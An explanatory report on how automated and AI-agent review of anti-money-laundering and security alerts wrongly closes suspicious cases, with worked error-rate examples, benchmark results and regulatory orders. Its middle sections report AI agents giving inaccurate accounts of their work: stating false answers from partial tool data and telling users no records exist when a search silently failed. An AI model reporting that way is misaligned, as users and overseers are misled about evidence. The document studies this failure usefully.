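# When automated alert review closes the wrong cases: how human oversight fails in compliance, and how it is tested

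## How are alerts reviewed, and what does a false closure mean?

Anti-money-laundering (AML) compliance is the work banks and other regulated firms do to spot customers who may be moving the proceeds of crime, and to report them to the authorities. Most of it starts with monitoring software, which compares deposits, withdrawals and payments with a set of rules or a statistical model and raises an alert when something looks unusual. An alert is a notice that some activity may be suspicious and needs a decision. Closure is the decision that the alert needs no further investigation, while escalation passes it on for a deeper look. Sanctions screening, fraud detection and computer security work in much the same way.

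In 2023, the research firm Datos Insights put the share of alerts that are false alarms at 90% to 95%, according to The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026). The article also cites an estimate that US institutions spend $35 billion to $40 billion a year on anti-money-laundering operations. So banks pay many people to review and close alerts, and they would like software to do more of this work. The danger is a false closure, in which a firm closes an alert that it should have escalated on the evidence it had or could have obtained.

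### From alert to report

The steps are easiest to follow in the United States, where FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* describes them for bank examiners. (FFIEC is the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, a joint body of the US banking regulators, and BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law on money laundering.)

American banks must report cash transactions that total more than $10,000 for one customer in a day, and some criminals split their cash into smaller sums to stay below that threshold. This is called structuring, and it is illegal in itself. In an invented example, a garden centre makes six cash deposits over two weeks in April, each between $8,500 and $9,500, for a total of about $54,000. The bank has a rule to detect this kind of pattern. One of the filters in FFIEC's manual flags smaller cash transactions, of $3,000 for example,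 that add up to $30,000 over 15 days. The deposits trigger the bank's rule, and an alert is added to the review queue.

An analyst picks up the alert for first review, which banks often call Level 1. The customer file shows a business that takes cash and sells plants, and it is spring, so the deposits may have an innocent explanation. FinCEN (the US Treasury's financial crime unit) and the bank regulators stated in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) that transactions near $10,000 do not by themselves oblige a bank to report. The bank must also know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer meant to evade the rule. To tell a busy season from structuring, the analyst can check last April's statements. The analyst closes the alert if they show the same rise, and sends it to Level 2 if deposits were flat.

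An investigator reviews the full transaction history, the other parties to the payments, earlier alerts and any press coverage, then writes a recommendation. An authorized person or committee then either closes the case or files a suspicious activity report (SAR), which a firm must send to the authorities when it suspects crime. US banks have 30 calendar days to file, or 60 if they cannot identify a suspect.

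FFIEC explains that this deadline runs from when a review finds the activity suspicious, not from when the monitoring system flags a transaction, because inheritances and house sales set off alerts too. In practice, an alert that an analyst closes at Level 1 never sets a deadline, and nothing later in the process brings the alert back to anyone's attention.

A false closure may also leave little record. FFIEC's manual contains older advice that banks should document their specific reasons for not filing, but it now defers to the 2025 guidance, in which FinCEN and the regulators say that banks don't have to, and that a short statement will usually do if they choose to write one. Other countries ask for more. *Procedures for the Reporting of Suspicious Transactions*, guidance from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE), calls for detailed descriptions of how firms disposed of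 their alerts, which would give anyone re-examining a closure months later more to work with.

Whether the closure of the garden centre's alert was false depends on the evidence available to the bank, not on the owner's guilt. Banks do not have to establish that a crime took place, and FFIEC treats the decision to file as an inherently subjective judgment. The closure was false if last April's statements were in the archive and showed no spring rise, but the analyst never opened them, even if the owner turns out to have a perfectly good explanation. If the owner really is laundering money, but the only sign of it is in an account at another bank and everything the first bank could see fits a seasonal business, then the bank was right to close the alert.

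The word "obtainable" makes the definition hard to apply. An analyst could in principle phone the branch, ask the customer for invoices or spend a week searching company registers. A firm must decide how much of this it expects at first review before it can say which closures were wrong, and two firms with identical alerts could decide differently.

### Who closes the alert?

In the oldest arrangement, software fetches the customer file and lays out the transactions, and an analyst reads them and decides. The consultancy McKinsey puts the productivity gain at only 15 to 20 percent in *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime*.

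Recommended closure is a bigger change. Software investigates the alert and proposes closing it, and a person confirms or rejects the proposal. OnePay, a financial technology company, has described how its agent (a program built on a large language model that can call up data and tools by itself) does this. The agent loads the company's compliance procedures, gathers and analyses the customer's records, searches the open web, and writes a report that recommends an outcome. A human analyst makes the final decision on every case. OnePay's engineers found that early versions with loose instructions skipped data sources or jumped to conclusions. They now make the agent follow a fixed sequence of steps, and they report a dramatic improvement but give no error rates.

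The software supplier FIS sells a similar product to American banks, built on Anthropic's Claude models. According to The Paypers, an analyst must explicitly confirm every closure, and every statement in the agent's summary links to its source record. Amalgamated Bank, which helped FIS design the product, projects that it will cut Level 1 review time by more than 90% and Level 2 investigation time by about 98%. If these forecasts hold, a twenty-minute Level 1 review would take under two minutes, and a ten-hour Level 2 investigation would take about twelve. The analyst confirming the closure would not have time to repeat the investigation, and so would mostly be judging the agent's account of the evidence.

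With auto-closure, software closes the alert without a person deciding on it. People deal with the exceptions and check a sample of the closed alerts. McKinsey's article describes a future close to this, in which humans handle only exceptions, oversight and coaching, each supervising 20 or more agents. Revolut, another financial technology company, may already be near it. Its executive Cetin Duransoy said that human investigators now work only on higher-risk cases, according to PYMNTS's *Revolut’s AI Outperforms Human Reviewers at Detecting Financial Crime*. The claim that the AI outperforms humans is Revolut's own, and it would mean little for false closures unless someone had rechecked the alerts that both the software and the humans closed.

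Another McKinsey report, summarised in The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*, does not go as far. It has agents prepare recommendations while people assess the findings, deal with gaps in the information and keep responsibility for decisions. Commerzbank's Hans-Georg Beyer says in it that "all judgments remain with our team".

The Paypers (2026) reported in October that Starling, a British bank, had deployed an agent that receives an alert, investigates it, writes the audit trail and issues a decision within 17 seconds. The agent sits inside the bank's core system, so it does not have to wait for data from elsewhere. Bernadette Smith, the bank's chief customer and banking officer, expects this work to depend in future on agents that act in milliseconds rather than on larger teams of analysts.

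Starling has not disclosed how far people review the agent's decisions. If an analyst confirms each closure, the 17 seconds cover only the agent's recommendation, and the slower human review comes afterwards. If nobody does, Starling has auto-closure. The Paypers lists other undisclosed details, including alert volumes, false-positive rates and whether the agent runs on an outside company's language model. Outsiders might reasonably want this information, given that the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, had earlier fined the bank £28,959,426 over failings in its financial crime controls. Even a published false-positive rate would reveal little about false closures, because it counts harmless alerts that took up somebody's time, not suspicious alerts that the agent closed.

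In a survey by the research firm Chartis, over 20% of banks had AI fully in operation in AML transaction monitoring. The share of banks that let software close alerts is probably smaller, because monitoring covers much more than closing alerts.

### Where a bank loses a suspicious case

A bank can miss a suspicious customer because no alert was raised, because a person or an automated system closed the alert, or because the investigation ended without a report. In each case the authorities receive no report, but the causes differ, and so do the tests that find them.

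Missing alerts are usually the result of where the bank set its thresholds. FFIEC gives the example of a bank whose structuring filter responds only to daily cash above $10,000. People who structure their deposits stay just below $10,000, so the filter misses the customers it is meant to catch. FFIEC tells banks to review and test their thresholds periodically. The direct way to do this is below-threshold testing (also called below-the-line testing). The bank samples activity that fell just short of triggering an alert, has investigators review it as if it had triggered one, and counts how much of it was suspicious. If they find a lot, the threshold is too high. *Model Risk Management and Tuning*, a study guide for compliance exams from Open Exam Prep, lists raising thresholds without this test to clear a backlog among the common traps.

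US examiners also have a cruder method that does not depend on the bank's thresholds. Under the FFIEC's examination procedures, they choose some customers, read two or three months of their account statements, mark whatever looks unusual, and check whether the monitoring system flagged it.

Quality assurance (QA) tests the alerts that a bank raised and then closed. Reviewers re-examine the evidence for a sample of these alerts to measure how often the decision to close was wrong. Investigations that ended without a report need a separate sample, and examiners take one to check whether the decision not to file was supported and reasonable. If the bank followed a sound process, examiners should not criticize it for one missed report unless the failure is significant or there is evidence of bad faith.

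A good result on one of these tests is no evidence about the others. Even a large sample of closed alerts cannot contain activity that never set off an alert. Fixing one stage can also cause cases to be missed at another. If the bank in FFIEC's example lowered its cash filter to $7,000, it would catch the structuring it used to miss, but it would also get thousands of new alerts about ordinary shopkeepers. If the same number of analysts had to clear them, or if the bank instructed its software to close more, some of the newly caught cases would be wrongly closed at first review, even as the bank's below-threshold test results improved. A bank could instead limit alerts to what its analysts can handle, but FFIEC tells examiners that a bank should not set its volume of alerts solely to suit the staff it has.

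QA takes place after an alert closes, whereas the checks a firm makes before closure can prevent a false closure. A second analyst might have to agree to the closure, or a rule might stop software from closing any alert on a high-risk customer. By the time of QA, the money may have gone. The firm can still reopen the alert and file a late report, but QA mainly produces an error rate. Under auto-closure, a person first looks at an alert during QA, and only if the alert is in the sample.

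Descriptions of AI systems use the term "quality assurance" more loosely. The Tribune reports McKinsey's view that 30% to 50% of a network of agents may need to be dedicated to quality assurance and traceability. If those agents check cases before closure, the firm still needs somebody to sample the cases they allowed to close, however many agents there are.

Independent testing is wider than either, because people who do not run the compliance programme audit all of it, including QA. An independent tester might find that the QA team can see the original analyst's conclusion before forming its own, or that its sample leaves out every alert that software closed. FFIEC lists the quality and extent of review by audit or independent parties among the factors examiners should consider when deciding how large their own sample should be.

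### Two error rates

In an invented example, a bank's monitoring system raises 100,000 alerts in a year, and 2,000 of them are suspicious, meaning that somebody should escalate them. Software closes 80,000 alerts, including 400 suspicious ones, and escalates the other 20,000.

| | Suspicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 400 | 79,600 | 80,000 |
| Escalated | 1,600 | 18,400 | 20,000 |
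| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The software closed 79,600 alerts correctly out of 80,000, so 99.5% of its closures were right. The remaining 0.5% is the false omission rate, the share of closed alerts that were in fact suspicious. Now divide the same 400 alerts by the 2,000 suspicious ones. The answer is 20%, and this is the false closure rate, the share of all suspicious alerts that the system closed. (Statisticians call it the false-negative rate.)

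Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. An analyst deciding how far to trust a particular closure should use the 0.5%, while a board that wants to know how much suspected crime the bank is letting through needs the 20%. If the board hears only that 99.5% of closures are right, it will probably conclude that the system is excellent, even though one in five suspicious alerts was wrongly closed.

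The 99.5% is less impressive than it sounds, because 98% of the alerts were harmless to begin with. Software that closed 80,000 alerts at random would be right about 98% of the time, but it would close about 1,600 of the 2,000 suspicious ones. Software that closed every alert would also be right 98% of the time and would miss all 2,000 suspicious ones. The system's improvement over these is the small gap between 98% and 99.5%, which nobody can judge without knowing the 98%.

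One rate converts into the other:

false closure rate = false omission rate × (share of alerts closed ÷ share of alerts that are suspicious)

In the example, the false closure rate is 0.5% × (80% ÷ 2%) = 20%. The accuracy of closures can't be used in place of this rate, because the rate also depends on how rare suspicious alerts are. With the same 80,000 closures and 400 mistakes, the bank could report 99.5% accuracy however many of the 100,000 alerts were suspicious. But it would have wrongly closed 4% of the suspicious alerts if there were 10,000 of them, and 40% if there were only 1,000.

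To calculate its false closure rate, a bank needs two counts. It already has the first, the 1,600 suspicious alerts that its investigators found among the escalated ones, provided they judged those correctly. It doesn't have the second, the 400 suspicious alerts that were closed, because its records don't distinguish them from other closures. If the bank follows the usual practice of counting every alert that led to nothing as a false alarm, it will count 98,400, including the 400 mistakes. It can find the mistakes only by reopening closed alerts and investigating them again, and on average 199 out of every 200 will be harmless.

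## Why does an automated system close suspicious alerts when evidence is missing?

Software investigates an alert mostly by searching for the customer's earlier alerts, the other parties to the payments and any press coverage. If it finds something worrying, it escalates the alert. Otherwise, it usually closes it. But a search can come back empty either because there was nothing to find or because the search could not have found what was there, and the result looks the same in both cases. The main error behind false closures is treating an empty result as proof that there was nothing to find.

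In the case of the garden centre with the six cash deposits, an agent searches the bank's archive for earlier alerts about the owner, gets no results, notes that there are no previous alerts and recommends closure. But suppose the bank gave every customer a new number when it replaced its database in 2022, and two old structuring alerts are still filed under the owner's old number. The agent's note would then be wrong, even though its search did return nothing.

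### What an empty search is worth

An empty search result should lower suspicion only to the extent that the search was likely to find something on a suspicious customer. The bank in the earlier example has 100,000 alerts a year, of which 2,000 (2%) are suspicious. If a search returns records for 1% of the 98,000 harmless alerts, perhaps because a customer shares a name with someone in the news, it returns nothing for the other 97,020.

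If the search finds records in 95% of the 2,000 suspicious cases, it comes back empty for only 100 of them. Those 100 are about 0.1% of the 97,120 alerts with an empty result, so closing one of these alerts is fairly safe. If the search finds records in only 30% of suspicious cases, it comes back empty for 1,400 of them, and an empty result lowers the chance that an alert is suspicious from 2% to about 1.4%. If the search failed or used the wrong customer number, it comes back empty for every alert, and the chance is still 2%.

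| How often the search finds records in suspicious cases | Suspicious alerts with an empty result | Harmless alerts with an empty result | Chance that an alert with an empty result is suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 97,020 | 0.1% |
| 30% | 1,400 | 97,020 | 1.4% |
| Never (the search failed) | 2,000 | 98,000 | 2% |

The general rule, which is Bayes' theorem written in odds, is:

odds after an empty result = odds before × (share of suspicious cases with an empty result ÷ share of harmless cases with an empty result)

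The fraction for the good search is 0.05 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.05, so the odds fall to about a twentieth of what they were. The fraction is 0.70 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.71, for the weak search and exactly 1 for the failed search.

If software closed every alert with an empty result, its false closure rate (the share of suspicious alerts it closes) would be 5% with the good search and 70% with the weak one. Yet 99.9% of its closures would be right with the good search, and 98.6% with the weak one.

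Running more searches helps if they are independent. If two weak searches both come back empty, the chance falls to about 1.0%, and it takes nine to get below 0.1%. But if all nine use the old customer number, then even though the case file looks very thorough, the chance stays at 2%.

### What agents did with empty searches in ALERT-BENCH

The most detailed test of whether agents make this mistake comes from computer security, not banking. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark called ALERT-BENCH. A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches a company's network for intruders. In the benchmark, an agent receives one alert and must either escalate or dismiss (close) it. The agent has to search the network's logs for evidence itself and decide when it has searched enough.

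The researchers replayed four days of recorded network activity, including an attack that ran from scanning web servers to an attempt to gain administrator rights. They took a sample of 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from the attack and 1,022 were benign. Every agent used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the same search tools. What differed was the way the researchers organised the work:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and decides in a single pass.
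- ReAct makes up to five searches one at a time, and each result guides the next.
- Self-Consistency runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes the majority decision.
- Self-Refine investigates, then criticises its own decision and may revise it.
- Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) investigates, writes itself checking questions, answers them and may revise its decision.

All five methods dismissed many of the attack alerts. Direct-Prompt, the simplest, dismissed the smallest share, 40.4%. ReAct and Self-Refine each dismissed slightly more than half, Self-Consistency 54.2% and CoVe 70.2%.

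The researchers then used the transcripts of all 6,235 investigations to separate those in which at least one search returned records from those in which none did. ReAct dismissed 30.3% of attack alerts when it found records and 98.6% when it found none. The figures were 37.6% and 96.2% for Self-Refine, and 27.6% and 80.0% for Direct-Prompt. For benign alerts, the dismissal rates differed by at most 2.8 percentage points, because the agents dismissed nearly all of them whether or not they found records.

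Across the five approaches, agents dismissed 1,148 alerts after finding no records. They were right 937 times and wrong 211 times, which means 18.4% of these dismissals were attacks. Among all alerts, the share was 18.0%, so an alert that an agent closed after finding nothing was about as likely to be an attack as one picked at random. Taken together, the empty searches were about as informative as the failed search in the bottom row of the table.

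For most of the 225 attack alerts, an agent could have found grounds to escalate. All five approaches had the same tools and logs, and at least one escalated 199 of the alerts. All five missed the other 26. The agents chose their own searches, so empty results were not assigned at random, and some misses probably happened because the attack left little trace. On the 120 attack alerts where both ReAct and Direct-Prompt found records, they made similar decisions, with ReAct escalating 79 and Direct-Prompt 85. ReAct did worse overall largely because it ended up with no records more often.

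More searching did not reliably help. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. By the arithmetic above, two empty results from weak searches should shift a judgment only a little. A drop this large would be reasonable if the searches reliably found evidence of attacks, but such searches would rarely come back empty twice when there was a real attack.

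Having the agent check its own work did not help either. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions during its review, correcting 16 wrong ones and making 79 correct ones wrong. Most of those changes turned dismissals into escalations, so the main harm was an increase in false alarms, from 8 to 65. CoVe changed 157 decisions, correcting 25 and making 132 wrong, and it missed more attacks. It correctly escalated 121 attack alerts before the review and only 67 after it. Self-Refine made 74 of its 95 changes without finding any new records, so it was mostly reinterpreting the same evidence.

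Tsegai and colleagues found that the agents made about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, but for four of the five agents, fewer searches returned records before a dismissal than before an escalation. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation, and CoVe averaged 1.68 and 2.55. One would want more evidence behind a dismissal, because an escalated alert gets a second look and a dismissed one doesn't.

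There are good reasons to doubt that the 40.4% figure would hold at a bank. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, is now an old model, and the five approaches were tested on one attack scenario. The model doesn't fully explain the result, though, because AIDA, a design the same researchers propose, missed 3.1% of the same attack alerts with the same model. The attack alerts were also very similar. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225, and no benign alert in the sample came from either rule. A one-line instruction to escalate every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms.

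Most of these alerts came from the same two scanning campaigns, so an agent that dismissed 40% of them would not have missed 40% of the attacks. One escalated alert might be enough to get an analyst to investigate. In AML work, a customer may set off only one alert, and if software closes it, there may be no other chance to catch the activity. Genuine cases are also much more common in the benchmark, at 18%, than at a bank, where the rate is perhaps 2%. The agent's behaviour probably does carry over to AML, because treating an empty result as reassuring is not specific to network logs.

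### Do newer models notice that something is missing?

Newer models are very good at judging security alerts when given the evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 caught 48 of 50 attack alerts on one data set and Claude 4.5 Sonnet caught all 50. On a second set, with only five attacks, each model caught four. But that benchmark gives the agent the relevant recording of network traffic, whereas ALERT-BENCH requires the agent to look for evidence itself. The high scores therefore show that the models can read evidence well, which is a different skill from noticing that evidence is missing.

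The second skill appears to be much weaker. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on live commercial databases that can fail without producing an error. One people-search service returned 28,417 results for the job level "vp" and none for "vice_president", and it reported success both times. The empty result doesn't show whether no such people exist or the database uses another word. When the models encountered such failures during ordinary tasks, they noticed in 12% of cases. In 41%, they wrongly told the user that no matching records existed.

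The researchers have ties to Monid, the company whose platform carried the database calls, so they have some commercial interest in the problem. They also chose fields where they already knew the published instructions were incomplete. The 41% therefore measures what happens after such a failure, not how often one happens. The same thing could happen at a bank if an agent searched old cases for "structuring" but the archive filed them under an internal code.

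An automated system can be more likely to give a false answer when it receives part of the evidence than when it receives none. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four models on tasks involving files, databases and web requests, with one tool deliberately broken at a time. When the system refused permission, the agents admitted in 78.1% of runs that they had no answer and stated a false one in 15.3%. When the tool returned only part of the data without warning, they stated a false answer in 38.3%. For example, an agent that receives only half of the rows adds them up and reports total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure is $48,750.

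Kaynar and colleagues use the term silent ingestion for cases where an agent accepts damaged data as valid when it first receives it and bases later steps on it. DeepSeek-V4, which recovered from faults more often than the other three models, still gave a false answer in 27.2% of the runs with partial data. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) describes a more ordinary case, in which a search tool returns at most five results, a limit stated in its instructions. When exactly five calendar events come back, the model treats them as the full list. If a similar limit gave an agent only three of the garden centre's six deposits, those three would total about $27,000, below the $30,000 in FFIEC's example of a structuring filter, and the alert would look like a mistake.

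Search engines cause a different problem because they may never return an empty page. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out that a search tool cannot detect when it has failed. It returns the closest passages it has, whether or not they answer the question. An agent looking for bad press about a customer could get ten articles about other people, find nothing damaging in them and record a clean result.

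Part of the problem is the limited set of answers the agent is allowed to give. In ALERT-BENCH, it could only escalate or dismiss. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) studies agents that receive a warning that a result may be wrong. They often mention the warning and lower their stated confidence, but still give a number. A short instruction that allowed them to answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%. So these models could use the warning, but by default they answered the question as though they had to.

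### Results from money-laundering data

There is less evidence from AML work itself. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) tested language models on synthetic alerts, using a laundering simulator and data modelled on a real bank's. A model given only the alert summary and some of the transactions escalated 60% of the suspicious alerts. This rose to 73% when a retrieval system also fetched customer details, bank policies and similar past cases, and to 75% with the researchers' full system, which also tests whether its conclusions change when facts change.

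Missing context led the system to escalate fewer suspicious alerts here, but it still did not escalate a quarter of them when the context was supplied. Not all of these were closed, because the system could also choose to keep monitoring a customer. A crude threshold rule escalated 78% of the suspicious alerts, more than any of the language-model systems. It did so by escalating many other alerts too, so only 18% of its escalations were suspicious, compared with 53% for the full system.

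GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, shows a related weakness on a harder task. *AMLBench* (2026) asks an agent to trace stolen or laundered funds through 24 real blockchain cases and list the relevant transfers in each. On average, GPT-6 Astra's queries returned 84.73% of the correct transfers, but its final lists included only 59.74% of them. In the Vulcan Forged case, it left out some outgoing transfers because it could not confirm their link to the original funds after mixing, which pools many people's coins to hide who owns which.

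Leaving out what one can't confirm makes sense in an accusation, but not when deciding whether to look further, because difficulty following money after mixing is a reason to keep investigating. The agent was less cautious in another case, where it submitted 333 transfers, of which 51 belonged. Tracing funds is also a different task from closing alerts, so these figures are weak evidence of how often Astra would close a suspicious alert.

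Reports from live anti-money-laundering systems tend to measure how many of the alerts shown to analysts were worthwhile, rather than how many suspicious cases the system missed. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. During a month in production, the share of its alerts that proved worthwhile rose from 61% to over 89%. This helped the three analysts who worked on the alerts, but the figure leaves out any mules whose accounts the system never showed them. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) finds that evaluations on stored data largely leave out tests with human reviewers and tests in which somebody tries to fool the system.

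None of these AML studies separates misses where the searches returned something from misses where they returned nothing, a comparison that Tsegai and colleagues did make. It is therefore unknown whether an AML agent's dismissal rate would also jump from around 30% to nearly 100% when its searches return nothing.

### Gaps in the customer's file

An agent can run every search correctly and still lack the evidence, because the bank either never recorded it or stored it elsewhere. Blank fields are the simplest case. Suppose the bank checks whether a customer's deposits exceed the turnover they declared when opening the account. If the turnover field is empty, the software may find no mismatch, and a careless summary then describes the activity as consistent with the customer's profile. Yes-or-no fields cause the same problem. A blank beside "politically exposed person" (someone in a prominent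 public position, whose money needs closer checks) could mean that the customer isn't one or that nobody asked.

An out-of-date field is worse than a missing one in one respect, because it supplies an innocent explanation rather than just failing to supply a guilty one. If the garden centre closed two years ago and the owner kept the account, the file still describes a business that takes cash in spring. The agent finds that explanation for the cash deposits, and nothing prompts it to search again.

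It is unclear how often missing evidence causes false closures at banks. The nearest count is in *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), which audited 15 tools that give agents access to biomedical databases. Missing data or missing fields was the most frequent type of problem, with 38 occurrences, while agents misinterpreted a result in only five cases. This suggests checking the data before the model, although the sample was illustrative and biomedical databases are very different from bank customer files.

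Other evidence exists but lies outside the alert. Software usually receives alerts one at a time, and each may have a decent explanation. Suppose the owner of the garden centre also has a florist's shop with an account at another branch, and his sister has a personal account at the same bank. Each account receives a few thousand dollars in cash every week. An agent that reviews only the florist's account would see what looks like an ordinary business. Only someone who compares the three accounts would see one family depositing cash in three places and sending all of it to the same company abroad.

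The same problem arises with separate alerts over time. An agent might close an alert in April as a seasonal rise, another in July as a summer sale and a third in October as stock for Christmas. Each explanation is plausible on its own, but a person who read all three together would start to doubt them. The problem gets worse if the agent consults the earlier closures, because it may take them as evidence that the bank has investigated the customer twice and found nothing.

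These are false closures because the bank holds all the records and could have connected them. If the sister banks elsewhere, the first bank normally cannot see her account, however thorough its first review is. *CyberAId* (2026) proposes a platform that would map transactions across e-wallets, bank accounts and cards, and let institutions share what they learn about laundering rings. The platform is an untested design, so the paper does not show how many wrong closures such sharing would prevent.

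### Scores that average away a warning

Many banks also give each alert a risk score and close those below a threshold. If the score is an average, low ratings on minor indicators can offset one serious sign. Say a bank rates ten indicators from 0 to 10. One customer scores 10 on a single indicator, because most of his money goes to a company linked to a sanctioned person, and 1 on the other nine. His average is 1.9. Another customer scores 2 on all ten, so her average is 2.0 and the bank ranks her as the greater risk.

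Chartis Research and Silent Eight's *The third era of alert adjudication* describes this as a known weakness of scoring systems. Silent Eight sells a competing product, so the claim needs better evidence than its word. Lim, Tae and colleagues (2026) provide some in *TRACK*. They trained models to identify suspicious accounts in five AML data sets. They compared their own model, which keeps the strongest reading of each feature across all of an account's transactions, with one that averages what it has learned about each transaction. They measured average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when suspicious accounts rank nearer the top of the list.

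Averaging scored lower than keeping the strongest reading on all five data sets. Averaging scored 0.137 against 0.467 on AMLworld, which is synthetic, and 0.443 against 0.672 on HOFINET, which holds real transfers between banks. The scores were nearly equal on AMLSim, another synthetic set (0.989 against 0.998). When the researchers added ordinary transactions to innocent accounts, the false-alarm rate under the strongest-reading method did not climb steadily. They tested this because a busy honest customer has more chances to do something odd, so keeping the strongest reading might raise more false alarms.

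Lim and colleagues' setup does favour their method, because they counted an account as suspicious if it contained at least one flagged transaction, so the worst transaction is what matters. In structuring, each deposit can look harmless on its own, and the pattern is in the total. A bank that replaced every average with a maximum would catch single bad transactions that an average can hide, but it could miss structuring.

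Averaging can also make missing data look like low risk. If the software enters 0 for any indicator it cannot calculate, a customer with three indicators at 6 and seven blanks scores 1.8. Averaging only the three known indicators would give 6. This is the same mistake as with the empty search, but here it is in a formula, and no transcript records an agent making it.

### Models that learn from old closures

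A bank can train a model to close alerts using its own past decisions, labeling the alerts that led to a report as suspicious and the closed ones as innocent. But the bank only learned the truth about the alerts that somebody investigated properly. For the rest, the label records an analyst's decision, which may have been wrong. Past decisions therefore determine which cases have a trustworthy answer, which researchers call the selective-labels problem.

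In the bank with 100,000 alerts, investigators confirmed 1,600 suspicious ones and software closed another 400. Training data from that year would include those 400 marked as innocent. If these errors were scattered at random, they might do fairly little harm, because the model would still be trained on four correctly labeled suspicious alerts for every mislabeled one.

Wrongly closed alerts are unlikely to be scattered at random. Suppose seasonal cash businesses account for 5,000 of the alerts, and 350 of those (7%) are suspicious. Because "busy season" is a handy explanation, the bank closed 300 of the suspicious alerts and escalated only 50. Its records therefore show a suspicious-alert rate of 1% for seasonal businesses (50 in 5,000), compared with 1.6% across all alerts. A model trained on these records would rate seasonal cash businesses as safer than average, when they are actually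 more than three times as risky as average.

The usual test of the model won't reveal this. The bank would keep some of last year's alerts out of training, run the model on them and count how often its decisions match the labels. Closing any of the 300 alerts would count as correct, while escalating one would count as a false alarm, and the bank may well adjust the model to escalate less often. Once the model is in use, the alerts it closes become next year's examples of innocent customers.

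An agent built on a general language model avoids that training but can pick up the same errors from the past cases it reads. Torres and colleagues designed a system that retrieves similar cases, with their outcomes where available, as evidence for a new decision. Analysts would find these cases useful too, and they will often point to the right decision. But if the bank wrongly closed 300 alerts on seasonal businesses, an agent reviewing the garden centre will find plenty of similar cases, nearly all of them closed. Data from a laundering simulator can't show how much damage this does, because it correctly labels which transactions are suspicious, while a bank's archive contains only the decisions that its analysts and software made.

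## What have regulators found, and what do they require?

Banks rarely disclose the alerts they wrongly closed, so outsiders learn about them mainly from regulators' orders against firms. Three American cases show where firms missed suspicious activity and why their own checks didn't catch it. The cases can't show how common such failures are, because regulators write orders only about firms they have investigated, and they may never investigate a bank whose software quietly closes the wrong alerts.

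### Community Federal: software that closed alerts needing review

Community Federal Savings Bank, in Woodhaven, New York, has greatly expanded its payment processing business since 2020, including payments that involve foreign institutions. Its regulator is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and federal savings associations. The bank and the OCC signed the *Consent Order* in April 2026, and the OCC (2026) announced it in May.

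The OCC found that the bank had not adjusted its monitoring thresholds to the growth of this business, so some suspicious payments probably never raised an alert. The alerts that did appear went to an automated triage system. Because of faults in its logic, data and methodology, the system closed alerts it should have passed on for further review. The bank neither admits nor denies these findings.

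The OCC does not describe the faults or explain what kind of software this was. A logic fault could be a rule that closes every alert below a certain amount, and a data fault could be a blank field that the software reads as zero. The OCC also found that the bank did not understand what some of its customers did or what their payments were for, which suggests that missing information may have played a part.

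The OCC also found that the system auto-closed "a very high percentage of all ingested alerts". Some press reports described this as a percentage of the alerts that deserved escalation, which would be much more serious. In the earlier example of a bank with 100,000 alerts, the software closed 80% of all alerts and 20% of the suspicious ones. The OCC's phrase corresponds to the 80%. A perfect system at that bank would have closed 98% of its alerts, so a high percentage doesn't prove error. The problem at Community Federal was that some of the closed alerts needed review, and the OCC has not published how many.

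The bank must hire an independent consultant to conduct a lookback, which re-examines past activity to find SARs the bank should have filed. The OCC must first accept the consultant and the method. The consultant will list the missing SARs and must also list every case in which the bank rejected a recommendation to file, with the bank's reasons. Otherwise, the bank could overrule the consultant without anyone outside knowing. If the method includes a random sample of auto-closed alerts, the results could also show what share of them was suspicious.

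Independent testing, the audit of the whole compliance programme, should have caught all this. But Community Federal's internal auditor missed the programme's weaknesses and did not properly test its high-risk areas.

Weak audits matter more now that examiners rely on them. Under the *Procedures* that the OCC (2025) wrote for community banks, examiners plan their work partly from a bank's own independent testing. Since February 2026, they have been able to rely more heavily on satisfactory testing, according to *OCC Moves to Loosen AML Oversight for Community Banks*, a report from ACAMS moneylaundering.com. The policy covers banks with less than $30 billion in assets. It saves work when a bank's auditor is good, but a clean report from a poor auditor gives examiners little reason to look for flaws in the audit.

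### UBS: wires that nobody counted and questions that nobody answered

In 2018, UBS Financial Services, the American brokerage arm of the Swiss bank UBS, paid $14.5 million over failings that included poor monitoring of foreign-currency wire transfers. It told FinCEN that a new automated system would fix the problem by mid-2019, but the system arrived in March 2021 and did not work properly until 2023. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) reports more than 61,500 poorly monitored wires since the first settlement, worth over $10.5 billion. UBS admitted the facts and received a $125 million penalty, which FinCEN called the largest it had ever imposed on a broker-dealer for such violations.

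Most of the missed cases never raised an alert. Before it had the new system, UBS monitored foreign-currency wires in its commodities accounts with a report that staff assembled by hand, taking a dozen steps to query four systems and paste the results into an Excel file. Code in the file then looked for households whose wires came to more than $300,000 in a month. For about two years, that code undercounted the value of the wires, which hid hundreds of transactions. For example, a household that had moved $350,000 might appear to have moved $280,000 and so raise no alert.

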